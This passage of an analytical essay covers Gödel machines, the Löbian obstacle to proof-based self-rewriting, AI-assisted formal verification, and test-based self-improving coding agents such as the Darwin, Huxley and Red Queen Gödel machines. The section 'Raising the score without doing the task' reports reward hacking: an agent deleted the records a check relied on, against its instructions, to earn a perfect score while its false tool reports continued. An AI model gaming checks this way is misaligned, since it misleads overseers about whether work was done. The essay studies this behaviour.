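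If its life is short enough, the machine may also run out of time before it finds a proof that exists. In reply to the worry that Rice's theorem makes every interesting improvement unprovable, Schmidhuber argues that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the machine can find the proofs in time.

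His more general reply is that where there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is true of proofs from the same axioms, since people can't derive what doesn't follow from them. But people also have other grounds for making changes. They adopted RSA encryption without a proof that nobody could break it, because many attempts to break it had failed. A Gödel machine averages over possible environments, but it can't weigh evidence for an unproved mathematical statement in this way unless its designers add axioms for this. People who trust ZFC can also act on the assumption that it is consistent, which a machine that uses ZFC can't prove. As Moser and colleagues point out, a rule that accepts only proved improvements must miss infinitely many others, and people don't have to follow that rule.

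### Whether the machine meets the Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's paper doesn't mention Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky raised the problem in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (2004), a mailing-list message written nine years before the tiling paper. He argued that before the machine can switch to a new proof verifier, it must prove that whatever the new verifier accepts is true. If the new verifier uses the same theory as the old one, that claim is the theory's soundness schema.

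The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the machine could prove something weaker, that any statement the new verifier accepts is either true or one the old verifier would have accepted too. Wei Dai, another participant, proposed requiring the two verifiers to accept exactly the same statements, since a new verifier is meant to be faster, not to prove new theorems. The machine can establish this by comparing the two programs, without assuming either is sound.

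These replies deal with Yudkowsky's objection as he stated it, but the target theorem is about utility. Suppose a new proof searcher goes through the same proofs as the old one in half the time. It will find every later rewrite sooner, which is good only if those rewrites are good. Say the machine earns 1 point a second, and a contradiction in its theory will eventually lead it to install a program that earns nothing. If the old searcher would reach that point after 400 seconds, the new one will reach it after 200 and lose 200 points. To prove that the faster searcher is better, the machine has to rule out such cases, which requires trusting proofs it hasn't seen. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, but he doesn't discuss this difficulty.

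The machine could avoid it by giving the saved time to the problem solver and having the new searcher examine the same proofs at the same moments as the old one. Both versions would make the same later rewrites at the same times, whether good or bad, and the new version would collect extra rewards in between. The machine can compare the two without trusting the rewrites, because any disaster would affect both equally. But it gives up the chance to find improvements sooner. It also has to prove that the two runs would match, which is difficult when proof techniques can read the code that has changed.

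Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines do face the obstacle. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent with a suggester, a verifier and a default policy of remaining a Gödel machine. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it could approve a switch program that installs another Gödel machine only if the new machine has a weaker theory.

Fallenstein and Soares also find a problem with evaluating the alternative to switching, which is to continue the search. The old program relies on proofs too, and it can't prove its own theory consistent. It therefore can't rule out that continuing the search would turn up a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some program is worth installing, and happen to install the best program possible. This outcome is implausible, but the target theorem requires a proof that switching is strictly better than continuing. They conclude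 that the machine can't prove that any given action is strictly better than the default.

The lever example shows that this conclusion is too strong. No other program can take control before second 150, so the machine can't earn more than 850 points by continuing, whatever proofs it finds, even if its theory is inconsistent. The new program only holds the lever and doesn't act on proofs, so the machine doesn't have to trust its successor's reasoning either. The target theorem is therefore provable without assuming that the theory is consistent.

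Their argument does apply when there is no such limit. Suppose the best switch program would hold the lever only 90% of the time and earn 792 points. If the search would find nothing else, switching is much better than continuing, which would earn 400. But the limit of 850 is no longer enough, so the machine has to prove that its search won't find a program that earns more than 792. If it knows how long it will live and how the environment behaves, it could in principle prove this by following its future search step by step, but the proof would take longer than the search itself, and the opportunity to switch would be gone. If the search had no time limit, proving that it will never accept anything would imply that the theory is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem the machine couldn't prove it at all.

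Schmidhuber's theorem and the Löbian obstacle are compatible. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites will not be destructive because the machine makes the first one only after proving that it is useful for all the rewrites that follow. The same is true of any rewrite the machine makes, but the obstacle makes such proofs hard to find when the new program will keep basing its decisions on proofs in the same theory, which is the case that matters most for repeated self-improvement.

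### Whether the machine would make even one rewrite

One forum commenter suggested leaving Löb's theorem aside and asking whether a Gödel machine would ever make a single rewrite. The commenter reasoned that an accepted rewrite has to beat everything the search might find later, so the first one will probably switch straight to the best strategy. In simple environments, such as the one with the lever, the machine can find this strategy and prove that it is best. But in other environments, no program can compute the best strategy, or the axioms are too weak to prove that it is best. The commenter saw no convincing reason to expect the search to ever succeed in those environments.

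The new program can contain a proof searcher and keep improving after the first rewrite. The rewrite then doesn't have to be as good to beat waiting, since the new program may still find whatever the old one would have found. But the machine has to prove that it will gain from rewrites its successor makes based on further proofs, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. If the new program stops searching, the machine doesn't have to trust later proofs, but it has to prove that the program is better than anything the search would have found.

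Small changes that leave the rest of the program alone have the best chance of avoiding both difficulties. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. In the supermarket example, the agent changes what it does for half an hour and then continues as before, so it can compare the evening with and without the trip without judging every later rewrite. This works only if the change has no effect on the later search. A machine could make many such changes without ever improving how it searches for proofs. Neither Schmidhuber's theorem nor Fallenstein and Soares's argument shows how often larger rewrites would be provable.

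The same commenter proposed a simpler machine in which an outer program that never changes runs an inner program that deals with the environment. The outer program searches for a proof that some other program would do better than the current inner program, and makes the replacement when it finds one. It can find many speed-ups without having to approve changes to itself, and the inner program could even be one that modifies itself, so the design keeps most of the hoped-for benefit. But it has the same weaknesses as a permanent verifier, since the inner program might tamper with the outer one or act on proofs in the same theory.

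## What proof-based rewriting costs in practice

Before a Gödel machine can make its first rewrite, somebody has to write true axioms about its hardware and surroundings and define improvement as a formula. Then the machine has to find a proof. Making proofs much easier to find would not make the axioms or the formula any easier to write.

The lever machine from the previous section shows how much harder some parts of this work can be than others. Its goal is easy to write down, because the machine only has to count points. Its proof ends by comparing 880 points with 850, which any theorem prover can do at once. But the proof also relies on the claims that the new program takes 20 seconds to install and that no other program can take control before second 150. On a real computer, both claims depend on the exact timing of the processor, the operating system and everything else that is running.

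In the version of the Gödel machine that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes, the designers have to supply the axioms and the utility function as data that the program can read but not change. A better proof searcher doesn't remove this requirement.

### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, began implementing the Gödel machine around 2011. He and Schmidhuber described their plans in a short 2011 conference paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. They published a second paper on the subject the next year.

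By 2011 they had worked on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. It ran a custom language whose programs could inspect and change themselves. The problem solver, the proof searcher and a scheduler that switches between them were to be written in this language.

They also restated the target theorem, which compares switching with continuing, in terms of what the computer still has to run. The machine could compare the two by deriving theorems from axioms, or it could copy its present state and run both alternatives in the copy until the answer was certain or time ran out. The second method still requires somebody to describe what the lever will yield, because the copy contains the machine but not the lever. It looks less demanding than the first because the machine runs programs instead of reasoning about them.

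Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver is always harmless. Until the first rewrite, the searcher only takes a fixed share of the processing time, say 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. They also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will turn itself into a poor program.

The eventual plan was to write the machine in assembly language, which consists of the processor's own instructions. Programs at this level can already read and change their own code, so the machine would no longer need the special language and could work with any compiled problem solver. But it would then need axioms for the processor's whole instruction set, which would take more work to describe than the special language.

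Steunebrink described later progress in a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built a system called Sleight, which translates Scheme programs and runs them on a virtual machine. A Sleight program can read and change the virtual machine's internal records, including its unfinished function calls and the values of all variables. Sleight also stores code in variables, so a running program can read and change all of its own code. The program can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

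Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows interruptions between them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

Earlier researchers had imagined an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below it, so that a program could always move up a level and change the rules it ran by. Steunebrink objected that the behaviour of such a tower would have no foundation, or a circular one. Sleight instead uses a single interpreter and imitates the tower with a stack of saved states. This also makes it easier to write axioms for the system, because there is only one set of rules to describe.

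Those axioms were still missing in 2013. Steunebrink was trying to encode Sleight's rules in a form that a program running on Sleight could reason about. He called the rules extremely simple, but saw possible theoretical obstacles, including Löb's theorem. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally assume that what they reason about doesn't change, but this prover would be part of the running code it was reasoning about, and it would have limited time. So Sleight programs could change themselves at almost any moment, but could not yet prove that a change was worth making.

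As a hedge, Steunebrink was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program. He expected that people would have to test and correct such systems as they grow, much as schools do with children.

### The falling price of proof

The classic example of a laborious proof is the verification of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of code. At that rate, 20 people would need a year to verify one complete rewrite of a program this size.

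In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this. A model that writes proofs can make things up without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed the same division between suggester and verifier for their agents in 2013. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person to manage the project.

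Less than a year after Kleppmann's prediction, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

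The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs and watch for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and the kernel, or core program, of the proof assistant Rocq checked every step. A fuzz test might try a billion inputs, while the proof covers all of the more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs under 64 megabytes.

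The guarantee has limits in several directions:

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points | code that these entry points never reach |
| inputs under 64 megabytes | larger inputs |
| crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | wrong answers |
| programs with a single thread | several threads working at once |
| static binaries, which contain all their code | code that the program loads from elsewhere as it runs |
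| a formal model of Linux and a RISC-V processor | faulty hardware, or the same library compiled for another processor |

An assertion, in the third row, is a check that a programmer writes into the code. The faulty doubling program x × x never crashes, so without a suitable assertion it could have a proof of this kind.

The seL4 proof establishes much more about its code. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). So the fall from 20 person-years to a few weeks comes partly from proving less, but most of it seems to be a real reduction in effort. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33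 per instruction. The proofs are no shorter than they were for seL4, but Claude can write them in far less time than people can.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in the widely used library libexpat. If a library needed repairs, the proof applies to the repaired version. Claude found no proof for some specifications, and Anthropic is publishing those as open targets.

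OpenNET also describes two stronger results from the project. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter agrees with a formal description of Python. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the version of Python that most people use. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining programs, roughly 850, behaved differently because of known edge cases. The proof could not reveal these differences because it compared the interpreter only with the formal description.

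*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors and harder to model. Both projects needed a formal account of a processor and of Linux, much like the axioms that Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's assembly version would have needed. Hardware axioms have therefore become easier to obtain too. A Gödel machine would also need axioms about how long its operations take, which a proof about crashes can leave out.

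The change is also visible in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and took months to verify. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community effort, planned to take several years, to write the proof in a form that the proof assistant Lean could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a Lean-checked proof in under two weeks, using about six billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. A certifier can now check mechanically that the program from the first section, which looks for a counterexample to the theorem before doubling its input, will never return anything.

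Claude followed Wiles's argument, so this result shows how much work it takes to write a proof out in full. The library proofs are better evidence of how hard it is to find a proof, since Claude had to work out why each program could not crash. Neither result helps where no proof exists. If an agent's own theory is consistent, the agent would find no proof of that consistency within the theory, whether it used six billion tokens or six trillion.

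### Deciding what to prove

Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* likewise reports that the slowest part of the project was writing the definitions and theorem statements, because people had to compare every line with the informal paper it came from. Most of the work went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them easily.

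A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions match the real program. In one of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database whose servers coordinate through a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Several leading language models, tested on writing such specifications, scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

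Proofs about compiled programs avoid some of this because they concern the file that the computer runs. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to trust the formal models of the processor and of Linux, and that both need checking by other means.

Even with a perfect model, the theorem may not match what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from algebra. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, which is 45. Researchers gave a language model the false claim that it is 51 and asked for a formal version. The model wrote a statement in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from that condition, including the false claim, and a checker would correctly accept the proof. In another study they cite, a system wrote formal statements that Lean could read 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% of its statements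 matched the intended meaning.

The designers of a Gödel machine could make the same mistake in its axioms. Suppose one axiom is that the machine's environment contains a whole number x with 3ˣ = 5. The theory is then inconsistent, and the machine can prove the target theorem for any switch program. In a long list of axioms about a real environment, the conflict would be much harder to notice. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. A Gödel machine can't do this at first, because its target theorem has a fixed form. But an agent that writes its own specifications could approve almost any rewrite.

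For some software, nobody knows what the right specification would be. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say precisely what an engine has to do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. He would therefore like people to say which properties of a program they have proved, instead of calling it "formally verified".

Neural networks are the hardest case. We know exactly what a network computes, because it is a long series of simple operations such as multiplication and addition. We can also state precise facts about it, such as that a slight change in a picture's brightness never changes the label it gives. But nobody has a formula that picks out pictures of cats, which is why engineers train networks on examples. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer either, so a language model has no way to state as a theorem that its new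 version is more helpful, and therefore cannot prove it.

If we replace the missing formula with a score on 1,000 labelled pictures, the agent can run both versions and compare their scores, so a proof adds nothing. A proof is valuable when it covers untested cases, and for those we need a definition that goes beyond the test.

Schmidhuber's design takes its rewards from the environment, which moves the problem of defining a good answer from the utility function to the axioms about the environment. If a person presses a button after every good answer, the utility function only has to count the presses. To prove that a new version will earn more of them, however, the machine needs axioms about which answers this person will like. A very weak axiom about the person may well be true, but the machine could hardly prove anything useful with it.

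This leaves a smaller role for proofs in systems built on neural networks. An agent could prove that a faster program for running its network gives the same outputs as the old one, or that the code around the network blocks every forbidden action. I think both proofs are worth having, but neither would establish that the network has become better at its task.

### Proving that the checker is right

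All these proofs depend on the program that checks them. Kleppmann describes this checker as a small piece of code that is itself verified, but not every proof assistant has such a checker. Keles notes that when mathematicians discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited an error in Lean's kernel.

Verifying a checker involves two claims. The first is that the program follows the rules of its theory, which is an ordinary statement about software that a theory can often prove about its own checker. The second is that the theory is sound, or at least consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness or consistency, so any project that tries to prove the second claim must rely on a stronger assumption.

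*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean. It is the first complete alternative to the standard checker, which is written in C++. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but runs 20% to 50% slower than the standard checker. Because Lean can be used to prove properties of programs written in Lean, it is possible to prove that this checker follows the rules of Lean's theory, and Carneiro reports first steps towards such a proof. Proving that the rules are consistent would require an assumption beyond Lean's axioms. Carneiro also plans to use the project to justify future changes to Lean's kernel, so people would approve rewrites of a verifier partly by proof.

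In 2020, a team around Matthieu Sozeau verified a separate checker for Rocq (then called Coq), the system that checked Claude's library proofs. The checker handles most of Coq's core language, and the team wrote the proof in Coq itself. They had to add the axiom that every calculation in the theory eventually ends. This axiom implies that the theory is consistent, so they could not have proved it in Coq alone.

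John Harrison had shown in 2006 how to arrange this for HOL Light, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL), which can make statements about functions and sets as well as individual numbers. He worked with a detailed model of HOL Light's core that left out its rules for making definitions. He used HOL to prove that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. He also used HOL with an added axiom, which provides a much larger collection of sets, to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent. In each case the theory used for the proof is stronger than the one proved consistent, as T1 is stronger than T0 in the chain of theories that an agent could hand down to its successors.

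Candle, from 2022, is a version of HOL Light verified down to its machine code. Its developers proved in HOL4, another proof assistant for the same logic, that every theorem Candle produces is valid in HOL. To interpret HOL's statements, they had to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists. HOL4 cannot prove this from its own axioms, because HOL would then prove its own consistency.

Milawa, a prover that Jared Davis built in the 2000s, comes closest to a self-modifying agent because it can replace its own proof checker. It starts with a very simple checker and moves through a series of more capable ones that accept larger proof steps. Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof that everything the new checker accepts can also be proved under the original rules. Goertzel and Dai suggested something similar for the Gödel machine in 2004.

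Such a proof shows only that each statement φ the new checker accepts is provable (□φ). Milawa then treats φ itself as a theorem. Because of Löb's theorem, Milawa's own logic could not justify that step in general, so the justification comes from a stronger one. Davis and Magnus Myreen proved in HOL4, whose logic is much stronger than Milawa's, that Milawa never accepts a false statement, and their proof covers the machine code that runs it. Milawa can keep replacing its checker indefinitely without weakening the theory, since every new checker is held to the same original rules. For the same reason, a new checker can find proofs faster but can never prove anything that those rules could not already prove.

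In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built the step from □φ to φ into HOL4. They assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the sets below it form a complete model of HOL. HOL4 can then prove that every theorem of ordinary HOL is true in the model. They also showed how to ensure that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so that φ itself follows. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the theory in which φ is concluded has an axiom that the theory in which φ was proved lacks.

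"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to extend its method to systems that replace themselves. People who want to trust one checker need only one extra assumption, which they can examine once. But when an agent hands over to a successor, which hands over to another, each handover that relies on this argument uses up a level of the hierarchy.

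## Self-rewriting systems that test instead of prove

An agent built on a language model can give its current and next versions the same tasks and count how many each one solves, although it can't prove that the next version will be more helpful. Several recent self-rewriting systems use such tests instead of proofs. They lose the guarantee that a proof provides, but they can evaluate rewrites that no existing theory could handle.

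The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, from a team that included researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests might seem certain to help a programming agent, but it could confuse the agent, depending on how the underlying language model was trained.

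### How the machine produces a new version

The machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent has only two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each round then goes like this:

1. The machine picks a parent from its archive, which holds every working agent so far.
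2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It suggests one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The machine tests the child on coding tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

A child doesn't have to score higher than its parent to enter the archive. If a rewrite turns out badly, the parent is still available for another attempt. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected them.

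The score instead affects how often an agent becomes a parent. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, the machine chooses it with a probability proportional to

> 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

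The agent can rewrite all of its own Python code, including its instructions, its tools and the order in which it works. It can't change the language model, the test tasks, the rule for choosing parents or the way the archive works. These fixed parts resemble the permanent verifier proposed for proof-based agents, but they use tests instead of a proof checker. Unlike a working proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof, a working test can give a bad agent a high score.

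### The scores and the comparison runs

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. The first is a version of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, from which people had removed the unsolvable tasks. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. To save money, the machine first gave each new agent 10 tasks. Only agents that did well enough got larger sets, of up to 200 tasks for SWE-bench and 60 for Polyglot.

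They also ran versions of the machine with one feature removed. These are the results from 2025, after 80 rounds of the full machine:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rewrites | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent writes all the rewrites | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

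The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a single poor rewrite made all later progress harder. The third row is the best test of whether self-improvement helped, because in that version the first agent rewrote all the others and never got better at rewriting. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full machine. So most of the gain seems to come from searching through many designs, and the other 11 points from agents getting better at rewriting.

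Even those 11 points need some caution, because a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs in the third and fourth rows cost about $10,000 each. But other evidence suggests that the agents got better at rewriting. In the full run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the two cheaper runs. Even so, almost half of the full machine's rewrites produced a child that couldn't continue the process.

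The Polyglot figure of 38.0% is also too high. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on the whole benchmark, it solved 30.7%, while the first agent solved 14.2%, almost the same as its earlier score. We should expect a drop like this when a system picks the highest of many scores on a small test, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. The suggested improvements also came from failures on those same tasks, so the agents may have become better suited to them than to the rest of the benchmark.

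In April 2025, the best open-source agent with a checked result solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the machine had roughly matched the work of human designers. SWE-bench has since lost much of its value as a measure of ability because its tasks are public and newer models have probably seen many of them in training. Zhang and colleagues suspected the same of the models they used. Such exposure affects the comparison between the first and last agents less, because both used the same model.

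Some of the improvements carried over to new conditions. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the first agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues tested that agent on Polyglot with two other models, it gained only about one point with each.

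The rewrites were sensible engineering. The machine gave its agents a way to view part of a file and replace one piece of text without overwriting the rest. It also made them try again if their first answer changed only the tests.

### Raising the score without doing the task

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to fix a fault in the language model. During very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and described the result, although it had run nothing. They wrote a check that looked for such false reports and scored each agent from 0 to 2.

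One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by solving part of the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after two rewrites, but it had removed the records that the check relied on, against its instructions, and the false reports continued. The agent had no access to the check, but it could change the code that supplied the check's evidence. Selection by score alone would have favored this second agent. Zhang and colleagues also found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could read the check's code.

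Moser and colleagues proved that every certifier misjudges some candidate, but they constructed that candidate for the proof. Here an ordinary search quickly found a misjudged candidate. In the main experiments, the model that suggested improvements had access to the hidden tests for the failed task, so its suggestions could have given the agent the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

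### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since rewriting its own program is a coding task. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in their work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin machine's scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

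Their machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 4 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 12 of 20. A scores higher than B individually, but the pooled totals are 10 of 30 for A and 16 of 30 for B, so the machine is more likely to choose B as the next parent. This kind of estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with later success. The machine also gives agents one test at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

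A comparison published at a 2026 conference started both machines from an agent that solved 40.0% of the 60 tasks. The Huxley machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks, but the Huxley machine used less than half the computing time, 517 processor-hours against 1,231.

A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. To check whether the improvement extended beyond those tasks, Wang and colleagues tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that weren't used in the search. By my calculation, it solved 83 of them, compared with 72 for the initial agent and 82 for a leading agent designed by people. It improved on the initial agent, but a one-task lead doesn't show that it was better than the human-designed one.

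Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of what an agent's descendants will achieve would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and its search uses resources, so the theorem leaves out much of what makes that machine's decisions difficult. The Huxley machine also has only an estimate of what an agent's descendants will achieve.

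### Letting the evaluators change

Other systems can rewrite more of themselves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent can develop its tools during a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that Gödel Agent and a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces their rewrites.

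A fixed benchmark stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve too. These are agents that use a language model to judge code, papers or proofs. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

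The Red Queen machine divides its search into periods, and within each period the same evaluator judges all the agents. At the end of a period, the machine tests this evaluator and its challengers on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as mathematical proofs that people have graded. The evaluator with the best result takes over. The machine deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because a pass from a lenient evaluator doesn't mean the same as a pass from a strict one.

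This gives a limited guarantee. If each evaluator's measured accuracy on the fixed examples is within 3 points of its true accuracy on them, a new evaluator can be at most 6 points less accurate than the old one. These losses could add up over many replacements, unless the machine tests the evaluators on every example. The guarantee also covers only the fixed examples. Iacob and colleagues call this set the anchor and write that it "bounds what evaluator evolution can achieve".

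In coding, the evolving evaluator works alongside ordinary tests. In 2026 results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen machine's best agent solved 82.1% of the tasks reserved for the final test, while a version with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%. The language model in a simple standard agent solved 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort and 83.0% at high effort, so the rewrites helped about as much as letting the model think longer. Combining the two raised the evolved agent's score to 85.7%. On Polyglot, the evolving evaluator's advantage over the fixed one was smaller, at 71.7% against 69.9%, or three tasks out of 166.

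The results for scientific papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for the version with a fixed evaluator. But one reviewer accepted 5% of the evolved writer's papers and another accepted 86%. No human expert judged the papers, so we can't tell which reviewer was more accurate.

Iacob and colleagues also found that the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator version accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. They corrected this in the Red Queen machine by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The machine then found a reviewer that treated both kinds about equally, although it agreed less often with the known verdicts. The machine searched for this reviewer after people had noticed the bias and decided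 what would count as fixing it.

### Statistical guarantees over many rounds

The more rewrites a system tests, the more likely it is to accept a harmful one by luck. If a test accepts harmful rewrites 5% of the time, a system that tests 30 of them has about a 79% chance of accepting at least one.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate and spreads a single allowance for risk over the series of rewrites. If the total allowance is 5% and there are 30 rounds, each test can have an error rate of only about 0.17%. This keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below 5%, but a rewrite needs very strong evidence to pass.

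*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that allows some mistakes but limits the expected proportion of accepted rewrites that make the agent unacceptably worse. In the main experiments, the limit was 30%, and "unacceptably worse" meant a loss of at least 10 percentage points in the true score.

TRUST works like a series of bets against the claim that the new version is unacceptably worse. It starts with a stake of 1 and runs the old and new versions on one task after another. If it always bets half its stake, and ignoring a correction for reused tasks, each clear win for the new version multiplies the stake by about 1.61. A tie multiplies it by about 1.06, and a clear loss halves it. If the new version really is unacceptably worse, the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.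 TRUST can therefore keep its error rate to 5% by accepting the rewrite only when the stake reaches 20.

A tie counts slightly in favour of the new version, so 56 ties in a row would be enough for it to pass. A rewrite can therefore pass without improving anything, as long as the evidence rules out a large loss.

The required stake falls as the agent accepts more rewrites, because one mistake makes up a smaller share of those accepted. If the 30% limit is split evenly over 30 rounds, the first rewrite needs a stake of 100. After four acceptances, a stake of 20 can be enough. A language model can shift more of the limit to rewrites that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its guesses are bad.

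The guarantee has three limits. It concerns an average over many possible runs, so a particular run could accept only bad rewrites. It also ignores losses smaller than 10 points, so three accepted rewrites could each lose 9 points without counting as mistakes. Finally, it depends on an assumption about reused test tasks. Later rewrites can become suited to tasks that the agent has already seen, which makes them look better than they are. TRUST corrects for this, but Gao and colleagues cannot work out from the data how large the correction should be.

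They compared several rules for accepting rewrites on three benchmarks of question answering and programming, with two language models and 30 rounds per run. The averages, from November 2026, are:

| Rule | Final gain in points | Accepted rewrites that brought no improvement | Largest fall in score during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
| PACE, which limits the risk in each round separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
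| Statistical Gödel Machine, two versions | 0 and 2.8 | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 points |

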